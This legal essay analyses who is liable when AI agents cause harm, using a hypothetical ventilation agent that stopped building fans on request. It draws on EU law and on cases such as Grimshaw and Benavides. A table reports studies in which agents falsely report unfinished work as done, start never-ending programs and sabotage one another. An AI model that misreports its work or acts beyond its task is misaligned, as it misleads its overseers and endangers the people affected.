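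Deployers can't easily copy this because they don't have the developer's conversations. Using a public collection of older chats, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in only 64% of comparisons. A failure can therefore count as discoverable under the developer's defence even if no reasonable landlord could have found it.

### From the laboratory to the landlord's building

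All of these studies appeared before 9 December 2026, when the revised Directive starts to apply to newly released products. They are in English and free to read online, so a developer using the defence under the new rules will struggle to argue that they were inaccessible, though it can still argue that they concerned a different problem from the one that caused the harm.

| Study | What is now hard to call undiscoverable | The developer's best reply |
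|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Agents report unfinished work as done and start programs that never stop | The software was at an early stage, and the researchers were trying to break it |
| Shen and colleagues | Agents that divide up a job can lose sight of a safety rule | The teams wrote software and business proposals and controlled no equipment |
| Anthropic | Agents with conflicting instructions sabotage one another | The outcome varied greatly between models |
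| Paliskara and colleagues | Separate agents fail urgent cases even when one of them has the facts | The researchers designed the scenarios so that not everyone could get what they wanted |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A team can miss dangers that the same model catches alone | The agents had two goals that nobody could have met together |
| Williams and colleagues | Replaying real conversations can expose new misbehaviour before release | The main results concern a chatbot's replies |

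These replies are partly persuasive. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. The gaps range from 59 points to three for a single model, so nobody can tell from these papers how often a particular set of ventilation agents will fail.

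The argument helps a landlord who says a small danger didn't justify an expensive precaution, since the studies don't show how large the danger was in that building. It also helps either defendant dispute causation, because the tenant has to prove that testing this workflow would have revealed this failure, and a result from a simulated clinic doesn't prove that.

It supports the development-risk defence much less. A developer that says team behaviour varies too much to predict from published results gives a good reason to test its own agent in a team. If a few dozen simulated noise complaints would have shown the fans stopping, the defect was discoverable, even if no published experiment covered ventilation.

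## How records of an assessment are used in court

The landlord wrote up its 500 test scenarios before anyone was hurt, which makes the record useful to both sides. Judges tend to trust documents written at the time more than witnesses' memories. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute over investment advice, an English judge thought that courts in commercial cases should place little if any reliance on what witnesses recall of conversations.

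Suppose the record contains the scenarios with their results, a page of reasons for choosing them, and the testers' comments. In scenario 212, a tester asked the ventilation agent for a quieter building, and it cut the fans to a fifth of their normal speed. The tester passed the scenario because the agent had done as asked, but added the comment "Check minimum airflow?", which nobody followed up.

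### The record in a negligence claim

The tenant can probably obtain all these records. In England, parties to a civil claim must normally disclose documents that harm their own case as well as those that help it, and American rules go further. German courts are more restrictive and usually expect a claimant to identify the specific document they want.

Asking a lawyer to file the assessment record wouldn't make it secret. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railwayman killed in a collision asked for the board's internal accident report. The House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over because preparing for a lawsuit was not its main purpose. An assessment a business carries out to decide whether its agents are ready has even less to do with a lawsuit.

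The landlord would rely on the record to prove that it took care before deployment. The page explaining its choice of scenarios could help more than the number of scenarios. If the landlord devoted most scenarios to missed repairs because missed repairs had injured tenants before, a court may accept that its priorities were sensible. The record also shows what the landlord asked the agents to do. If the developer claims that the job was unsuitable for them, the landlord can compare it with the developer's sales material.

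The tenant would first point out that the agents never instructed one another in any of the 500 scenarios. Scenario 212 is more damaging to the landlord, because it shows that the ventilation agent would reduce ventilation to cut noise and that somebody working for the landlord had noticed. The landlord could reply that the fans only slowed down and that no boiler was leaking at the time. That reply is weak, because courts usually ask only whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, and the tester's question was about that kind of harm.

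Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts should also examine the AI system itself and treat its safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care behind it. The missing lower limit on airflow would then count against the people who left it out, whatever they had written down.

### Ford's crash tests

*Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981) is the classic example of plaintiffs using a company's own tests against it. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Fuel tanks had ruptured at 21 mph in Ford's crash tests of the design.

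The jury also heard that changes costing a total of $15.30 a car would have kept the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 mph. In one internal report, staff recommended delaying some tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award. It found that Ford's managers could have corrected the design cheaply but had delayed doing so, "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

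Many people remember the Ford Pinto case for a memo that valued a human life at about $200,000. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, about fires in cars that roll over. The judge kept the memo out of the trial, as the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991, but the crash tests and the list of prices were damaging enough without it.

Ford might have had to compensate Grimshaw even if it had never tested the car, because California already made manufacturers liable for defective designs whether or not they were at fault. The tests mattered most to the award of punitive damages. The landlord's record would be similar if scenario 212 were followed by a €500 quotation for a fixed control and a note postponing the purchase until next year. German courts don't award punitive damages and English courts seldom do, but the note would still make carelessness easy to prove.

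### Tesla's missing crash data

In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), the jury put a third of the blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot on Tesla. George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

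After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of its camera and sensor data. Tesla said throughout the exchange of evidence it had never received the complete snapshot from McGee's car. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla had the complete snapshot on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs found this out only after they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data within minutes. Tesla said it had searched its indexes for the car's identifiers, found nothing, and made an honest mistake.

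The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to give judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proved. American courts usually impose such severe sanctions only for wilful or bad-faith conduct. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

Both sides relied on the same data at trial. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. The plaintiffs also said that the radar had detected the parked car from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away.

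Tesla's handling of the data probably hurt its case more than the data did. Someone who knew the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla later complained that evidence about the dispute was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

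Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The appeal could decide how far a record of safety work protects a company from punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law rules them out when a manufacturer has complied with industry standards or taken steps to reduce the risks. It points to Tesla's studies of drivers' attention and the changes Tesla made to discourage misuse. It also cites a 1986 case in which the Florida Supreme Court rejected punitive damages against Chrysler, partly because the company had tested its car and corrected some of the problems.

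A second Autopilot case supports this argument. In 2023 a Florida judge found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). The judge allowed a claim for punitive damages, but a state appeals court rejected it in 2025. If the Eleventh Circuit takes the same approach, Tesla could avoid the $200 million in punitive damages but still owe about $43 million in compensation.

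### Disclosure under Article 9

In a claim under the revised Directive, the developer will often have the most useful documents. These may include complaints from other landlords, its own test results and a log of which model was running on the night of the accident.

Under Article 9, the tenant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Hospital records and proof that the fans had stopped should be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

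If the developer responds to the order with a mass of data that the tenant can't understand, a court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form, provided the cost and effort are proportionate. According to recital 42, the evidence can include documents the defendant has to create by compiling what it holds. These rules would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who accused Tesla of handing over data in an unsearchable format.

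Article 9 does not directly cover the landlord's record of the 500 scenarios, because the landlord is not the defendant in this claim and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The developer might want the record as much as the tenant does, because it could present 500 scenarios without an accident as evidence that its agent was safe. The developer can also ask the tenant for evidence, such as messages about the noise.

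### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 lightens the tenant's burden of proof by requiring courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The developer has the right to rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive contains no guidance on how to do so, so the answers in the table follow from the wording of each rule.

| What the tenant shows | What the court presumes | How the developer can answer |
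|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | It never had the evidence, or the agent was safe anyway |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The agent complied, the rule concerns another risk, or the agent was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury | A defect | The agent worked normally, or something else stopped the fans |
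| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | A causal link | The gas would have poisoned the tenant even with the fans running |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is not that difficult, the claim is not likely, or the opposite is true |

The disclosure rule doesn't mention intent. A company in Tesla's position, with the data on its own servers, might therefore face a presumption that its product was defective even if it had honestly failed to find the data. It would then have to prove that the product was safe. A court could still decide that late disclosure makes up for the failure to disclose on time, since the legislators wanted the presumption to encourage companies to comply.

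The rule on excessive difficulty is likely to matter most for AI agents. The legislators give machine learning as an example of complex technology. They wrote that a claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it or explain how the AI system works.

A German judge normally has to be convinced to the point of having no reasonable doubt, so a tenant whose claim is 60% likely to be true would lose. If "likely" means more likely than not, the same tenant could benefit from the presumption, and the developer would have to prove that its agent was not defective.

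A court's finding on whether a defect is likely could depend on the landlord's record. The developer would rely on the 500 scenarios without an accident, and the tenant on scenario 212.

### Warnings that change what people do

The developer may also have its own document, such as a manual with many warnings. Under recital 31, warnings can't make a defective product safe, however many side effects they list. But Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, so some warnings matter more than others.

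A warning that the agent may act in unexpected ways gives the landlord no way to deal with the danger except not to use the agent, and the tenant never sees the warning.

A more useful warning would be, "Do not connect this agent to fans in a building with a boiler unless a fixed control keeps the fans running." A landlord can follow that instruction, so it may narrow the agent's foreseeable use. How far depends on whether landlords can be expected to obey it. If the developer's data show that 4,000 of its 20,000 customers run the agent without the control, the developer can't call that use unforeseeable. The developer could have prevented the software from starting until it detected the control.

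Tesla faced a similar difficulty when Bloom let the claim about inadequate warnings go to trial, even though McGee had ignored the company's repeated warnings to pay attention. She did so partly because the risks might be hard to extract from the manual on the car's touchscreen, Stempel reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). According to a post from Marquette University Law School, Bloom also held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have used geofencing, which restricts a feature to certain places.

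Business groups object that this asks too much of manufacturers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such restrictions were not customary in 2019, that drivers would not have expected them, and that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous. Custom is a weaker argument under the revised Directive, where the standard is what the public may expect.

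A specific warning can also weaken the landlord's position in court. Once the landlord has read that the fans need a fixed control, it can't argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The developer would also have a better chance of recovering from the landlord a share of the compensation paid to the tenant.

### Logs and test reports under the AI Act

The landlord's record is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require some businesses to keep one. The developer of a high-risk AI system must identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks and keep technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

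These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them that year. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

An agent that controls one building's ventilation probably falls into neither group. The clinic's booking agent is a closer case, because deciding which patients can wait may count as emergency triage.

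Where the duties apply, a missing log can itself help the claimant. Under Recital 46, a product without legally required logging equipment should be presumed defective. A missing signature on a test report is less likely to trigger this presumption, which applies only if the broken rule was meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.

A victim has three years to sue, but a business may lawfully delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them. Victims should therefore ask for the logs quickly. The ten-year period for keeping technical documentation matches the Directive's normal limit on claims much better.

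Developers of general-purpose models have had to document their testing since August 2025, with a later deadline for older models. They must also give firms that build products with a model information about its abilities and limits. The tenant could ask the court to order the agent's developer to disclose the information it received from the model's developer.

### Does the law reward firms for not looking?

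Scenario 212 weakens the landlord's case only because a tester ran it and wrote down a question. A landlord who had tested less carefully would have no such record to disclose. Critics can therefore argue that these rules give firms a reason to test less, or at least to write less down.

In experiments that Kip Viscusi published in 2000, people acting as jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. Yet negligence law expects companies to make much the same comparison.

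Ignorance is often not a defence, although the objection assumes it is. It did not protect the asbestos manufacturers in *Borel* from liability, and it does not help a developer that relies on the development-risk defence.

Courts can also hold a missing record against the party that should have made it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman's widow claimed for his hearing loss, but the company had never measured the noise on its ships, although it should have. The Court of Appeal said that a defendant that makes evidence hard to obtain "must run the risk of adverse factual findings". Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 1988, after a lemonade bottle exploded and injured a child. It held that a bottler that fails to inspect its bottles and preserve the results may have to prove that the defect arose after the bottle left its factory.

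In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another claim about hearing loss, however, the Court of Appeal held that a claimant doesn't automatically win because a noise survey is missing. The judge still has to look at the rest of the evidence.

Whether a deployer saves money by not testing depends largely on the cost of removing the danger. On the higher estimate of the landlord's risk, the expected loss is €40,000 a year. Suppose a €2,000 test would reveal the danger and the €500 control would remove it. If the landlord had to pay only for dangers it knew about, not testing would save €2,500. But if it also has to pay for dangers it should have found, testing and adding the control is cheaper whenever an injured tenant would have more than a 1 in 16 chance of winning.

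If the only possible repair costs €30,000, testing and repairing the system would cost €32,000, which is worthwhile for the landlord only if the tenant's chance of winning is above 80%. Many tenants never sue, and others can't prove causation, so a landlord who expects a test to reveal the need for an expensive repair has a reason not to test. Texas's defence for firms that find their own violations doesn't remove that reason, because it doesn't apply to claims by injured people.

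The developer gains less from ignorance, since it must pay for a defective agent whether or not it knew of the defect. It may still prefer that its engineers not write down their doubts, particularly in America, where a document like Ford's can lead to punitive damages. It is most tempted when the engineers suspect the whole design is unsafe, because acting on an honest test might then mean withdrawing the product.

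## Who is liable when an agent goes beyond its assessment

An assessment can also affect which firm has to pay. The European Union's revised Directive makes manufacturers and some other suppliers liable even when they are not at fault, but a landlord that only uses an agent is normally liable to the tenant only if it was careless. The landlord loses that protection if it counts as a manufacturer, which can happen even if it has never built an AI model.

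### How a deployer becomes a manufacturer

Branding is the simplest way to become a manufacturer in law. Under Article 4(10), anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it counts as one. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), the Court of Justice applied a similar rule in the 1985 Directive to a coffee machine that had caused a fire in Finland. It held that Philips could count as the producer because its trademark was on the machine, even though a subsidiary had made it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for the agent's defects even if the company was not at fault. A landlord whose tenants use an app called "Parkview Assistant" runs a similar risk, although it could argue that it has branded only the app and not the agent that controls the fans.

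A business is also a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use. The landlord bought three finished agents and connected them. If it used connections that the developers had already built, it seems to be a user rather than a manufacturer. If it wrote a program that turns tenants' messages into commands for the fans, it has developed a product, because software counts as one. Hiring a contractor to write the program might not change this, because the definition of a manufacturer also covers anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured".

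The landlord could be liable for the workflow even if it never sold it, because manufacturers are also liable for products they put into service. Under Article 4(9), that includes the first commercial use of a product that nobody has sold.

No court has decided how much programming turns a user into a manufacturer. The question matters to small businesses because an AI model can now do that programming from a few sentences of instructions.

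A deployer can also become a manufacturer by changing somebody else's product. Article 8(2) applies to anyone who "substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service.

"Outside the manufacturer's control" could describe either the product or the modification. The second reading seems better, and recital 39 uses the phrase that way. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can update it, so under the first reading the landlord could argue that a hosted agent is never outside the manufacturer's control. A customer could then put a hosted agent to a dangerous new use and avoid a manufacturer's liability merely because the developer could still send updates.

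### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 4(18), a court first checks whether other laws on product safety define which changes are substantial, and uses that definition if there is one. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

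Recital 39 is looser because it treats a change in a product's risk profile as enough by itself. That wording favours claimants, but a recital can't override an article.

Several EU laws have their own tests, some of which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares.

| Law | When a change is substantial |
|---|---|
| Revised Directive, if no other test applies | It alters performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way, and it also changes or creates a hazard or raises the risk |
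| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the assessed purpose |
| Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products | It affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a hazard or increases a risk |

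The choice of test could matter for the ventilation agent. The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027 and covers software that connects to a network. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that customers use purely as a web service may fall outside the Act. If a court used the Act's test, a landlord that gave the agent a new purpose could become its manufacturer even if the new purpose was no more dangerous. The tenant would still have to prove that the modified agent was defective.

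### Why the manufacturer's assessment matters more than the landlord's

The landlord's 500 scenarios are not the yardstick in the Directive's own test, because Article 4(18) refers to the *manufacturer's* initial risk assessment.

Suppose the developer assessed its ventilation agent in combination with other software, including programs that ask for less noise. If the landlord then connects a messaging agent, the developer foresaw that change, so the landlord does not become the ventilation agent's manufacturer. Suppose instead that the developer assessed only an agent that follows a timetable and responds to humidity sensors. Connecting the messaging agent lets tenants' complaints influence the fans, which changes the ventilation agent's performance in a way the developer did not foresee and creates a new danger. If connecting the agents counts as modifying one of them, the landlord becomes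 a manufacturer in this second case, although it did the same thing in both.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a similar choice, in which providers decide how broadly to scope the first assessment. This affects who has to reassess the system after a change. Under the revised Directive, a developer that wants its customers to bear more of the risk seems to have a reason to assess as little as possible.

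That strategy has limits. However narrow the assessment, the developer would remain liable for a defect that the agent already had when it went on sale, even if the landlord had become liable too. Customers may also avoid an agent if its maker has assessed very little of its behaviour.

The landlord would have its own defence, because a business that modifies a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. If the landlord had rewritten the agent's instructions about noise, but the fans stopped because of a fault in the developer's timer, the landlord would not have to pay as a manufacturer.

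A broad assessment makes it harder for the developer to use the development-risk defence. A developer that has listed noise complaints among the things that might stop the fans can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the danger. The developer also shouldn't be able to keep customers from becoming manufacturers, or reassure them that they won't, by including one sentence in the assessment about connecting "any software". Article 4(18) refers to what the *risk assessment* foresaw, which suggests that the developer must have considered what could go wrong.

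### Deployers that become providers under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system's provider is the firm responsible for it. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can become a provider: putting its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

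In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be substantial modifications if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The case is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score applicants need on the vendor's settings page.

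Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications.

Under the AI Act, when a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider stops being its provider. The revised Directive, by contrast, can add a second manufacturer without releasing the first from liability. An injured person might therefore be able to sue both the deployer and the original provider, even though only the deployer now has a provider's duties under the Act.

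In July 2026 the EU amended Article 25 to require more help from the original provider. It must give the new provider the technical documentation, testing access, and information about known limitations and failure modes that the new provider needs to comply. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Like any other warning, that statement would not by itself protect it from an injured person's claim under the revised Directive.

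According to recital 13 of the revised Directive, the law should treat software developers, including providers under the AI Act, as manufacturers. Claimants are therefore likely to argue that a deployer that becomes a provider is also a manufacturer.

But a developer can be a manufacturer without having to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, the purpose a provider gives a system determines whether it performs a safety function. Systems that only automate tasks or improve efficiency don't count as performing one. A developer that sells its ventilation agent purely to save energy may therefore avoid the high-risk rules, but the public can still expect the agent not to leave people without fresh air.

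### New uses, new parts and new behaviour

A clinic that lets its booking agent decide which patients can wait has given the agent a new purpose. If that purpose counts as emergency triage, the clinic can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the agent's code. Its position under the revised Directive is less clear, because "a modification of a product" suggests that the clinic must do more to the agent than give it different work. Rewriting the agent's instructions and connecting it to patients' records would probably count as a modification. If the developer's risk assessment already covered triage, the clinic would remain a user.

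Changes to an agent's parts are easier to deal with. The developer remains liable for defects in its own updates. When the deployer replaces a tool, a court would apply the test for substantial modification in Article 4(18). Swapping one calendar program for another is unlikely to meet that test, but replacing a tool that reads the fans' speed with one that can change it could easily do so.

Small updates can also add up. Schnurr would generally leave routine updates outside the AI Act's rule, but suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many minor changes together amount to a substantial one. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies that update their software often would benefit from the lenient part of this proposal.)

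Nobody changed anything in the landlord's building before the fans stopped. Article 8(2) applies to a "natural or legal person" who modifies a product, and an agent is neither, so the agent's new behaviour alone can't make the landlord a manufacturer.

A substantial modification through continuous learning, which recital 40 recognises, can still matter for the developer because it restarts the ten-year limit on claims. If the developer releases its agent in January 2027 and learning substantially changes the agent in May 2030, the right to compensation for a defect in the modified agent would normally end in May 2040 instead of January 2037.

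If the developer designed the agent to learn from its customers, it would have a weak argument for blaming the landlord for feedback that taught the agent to value quiet. Recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms in the software for which the developer remains liable.

Many agents don't learn in this way. Nannini and colleagues don't think an agent undergoes a substantial modification under the AI Act when it chooses from a documented list of tools, provided that the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. They find it much harder to classify an agent that combines its tools in ways nobody anticipated, or whose memory builds up over months until its behaviour changes. The EU's usual test for software was designed for separate events such as updates, but this kind of change has no clear date.

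They conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on sale in the EU if its provider can't trace such changes. They wrote this in April 2026, before the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules, so for new systems their conclusion is mainly a warning about 2027 and 2028.

Deployers can already use their practical advice, which is to keep dated copies of an agent's tools, memory and permissions in order to tell ordinary variation from a real change. A landlord with such copies could prove that it had not altered the agent between testing it and the accident, and so had not become the agent's manufacturer by modifying it.

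An agent can take on a new purpose that nobody chose. For example, an office assistant might start ranking job applicants as a step towards a broader goal. Schnurr thinks Article 25 of the AI Act is poorly suited to this, because it applies to someone who changed the system's purpose.

### One workflow with three suppliers

Schnurr also describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The vendor of the risk system then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system was validated with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The combination may therefore have become more dangerous without any vendor making a substantial modification.

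The landlord could have the same problem if its agents came from three suppliers. Suppose the messaging agent turned a noise complaint into a request for silence, the scheduling agent passed it on, and the ventilation agent acted on it. The tenant's most obvious claim is against the ventilation agent's maker, because that agent stopped the fans without checking the boiler. The tenant could also sue the messaging agent's maker, but would have to prove that this agent was defective too. The scheduling agent's maker probably faces little risk of liability if its agent passed the request on accurately.

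A court might find that each agent was acceptably safe by itself, which would leave the tenant with no defective agent to blame. But if the landlord developed the workflow for its own use, the workflow is a product, and it can be defective even if none of its parts is. As the workflow's manufacturer, the landlord would also be liable under Article 8(1) for defects in the agents it had built into it. If the landlord was only a user, the tenant would have to prove negligence.

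This makes the words "for their own use" in Article 4(10) very important for agent workflows. A broad interpretation would help victims when suppliers blame one another, but would also make a small business liable without fault for connecting software it can't inspect. A narrow interpretation would protect that business and leave some injured people with nobody to sue under the Directive.

Treating the workflow as a product would give the ventilation agent's maker another defence. A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the larger product's defect comes from that product's design, or from instructions that the larger product's manufacturer gave to the component's maker. The landlord's everyday commands to the agent are probably not such instructions, but the way the landlord connected the agents is part of the workflow's design. The tenant would reply that an agent that cuts off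 the air on request is defective however the workflow is designed.

A supplier can also become responsible for another company's agent by presenting it as part of its own product. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app. If the app is defective, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even if the customer downloaded the app from another company's website after buying the television. A developer that advertises its ventilation agent as including another firm's messaging service would be in much the same position.

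### Dividing the bill

The tenant doesn't have to work out how much each firm contributed. Suppose the tenant loses €200,000, the ventilation and messaging agents are both defective, and the landlord was negligent. Under Article 12, the tenant can claim the full €200,000 from either developer. National law will usually allow the same claim against the landlord, though the tenant can't collect the money twice.

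If the ventilation agent's developer pays the full €200,000, it can claim contributions from the others under national law. If the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to that developer, 30% to the landlord and 20% to the messaging agent's developer, the first developer gets back €60,000 from the landlord and €40,000 from the other developer, and bears the remaining €100,000.

If the messaging agent's developer is bankrupt, German law requires the other two to cover its €40,000 share in proportion to their own shares. The ventilation agent's developer then bears €125,000 and the landlord €75,000, so the tenant still receives €200,000.

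The landlord's record could change these percentages considerably. German courts look mainly at how far each party caused the damage, while English courts decide what is fair given each party's responsibility. The landlord could use its 500 scenarios to argue for a smaller share, and the developers could use the unanswered question in scenario 212 to argue that the landlord should bear more.

If someone hacked the messaging agent through a security flaw that made it defective, its developer would still have to pay the tenant in full, and could then try to recover money from the hacker. But the tenant could receive less, or nothing, if they had been careless themselves, for example by taping over the air vents.

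### What contracts can change

Businesses can agree in advance which of them will finally bear a loss, but under Article 15 they can't use a contract to limit or exclude an injured person's rights under the Directive. The landlord therefore can't use a clause in the lease to escape a manufacturer's liability. English law likewise doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

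Suppose the landlord, as the workflow's manufacturer, pays the tenant €200,000 for an accident caused entirely by the ventilation agent. The landlord's contract with the developer caps its total recovery at one year's fees, which are €3,000. If the cap is valid, the landlord bears €197,000. If the tenant had sued the developer instead, the cap would not have applied and the developer would have borne the €200,000. A court might refuse to enforce such a cap, because English and German law both restrict unreasonable standard terms even between businesses.

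A developer can also limit its promises to what it assessed. For example, it might agree to cover the landlord's liability only while the agent is connected to software on an approved list. A landlord who connected another agent could both lose that cover and become a manufacturer.

The AI Act leaves more to contracts. A company that puts its name on another firm's high-risk system can agree with that firm that the firm will keep the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with most of its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Even a landlord whose system is not high-risk could sensibly ask for similar terms, including notice of updates and a chance to test them first.

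Contracts matter most for losses that the Directive doesn't cover. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the customer's claim would depend on the bank's terms, the agent supplier's terms and payments law. The shop's claim for €40,000 in lost trade may also depend on what its lease requires of the landlord.

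### Insurers' exclusions

A landlord that can't pass the risk to its suppliers may try to insure against it. Nannini and colleagues write that traditional insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage through broad exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because an agent's risks may change faster than insurers can recalculate them.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from general liability cover. It probably applies to harm caused by an agent built on a language model. If a landlord's policy has this exclusion, the insurer might pay for harm caused by a caretaker carelessly stopping the fans, but not for the same harm caused by an agent.

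Some specialist insurance depends on an assessment. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Such a policy suits a chatbot whose answers become less accurate over time, but it is less useful for a ventilation agent that does something nobody measured, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

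The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by 9 December 2030. Until then, a tenant could win a claim against a landlord or developer that has neither insurance nor enough money to pay. Article 8(5) allows countries to set up schemes to compensate such victims, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.
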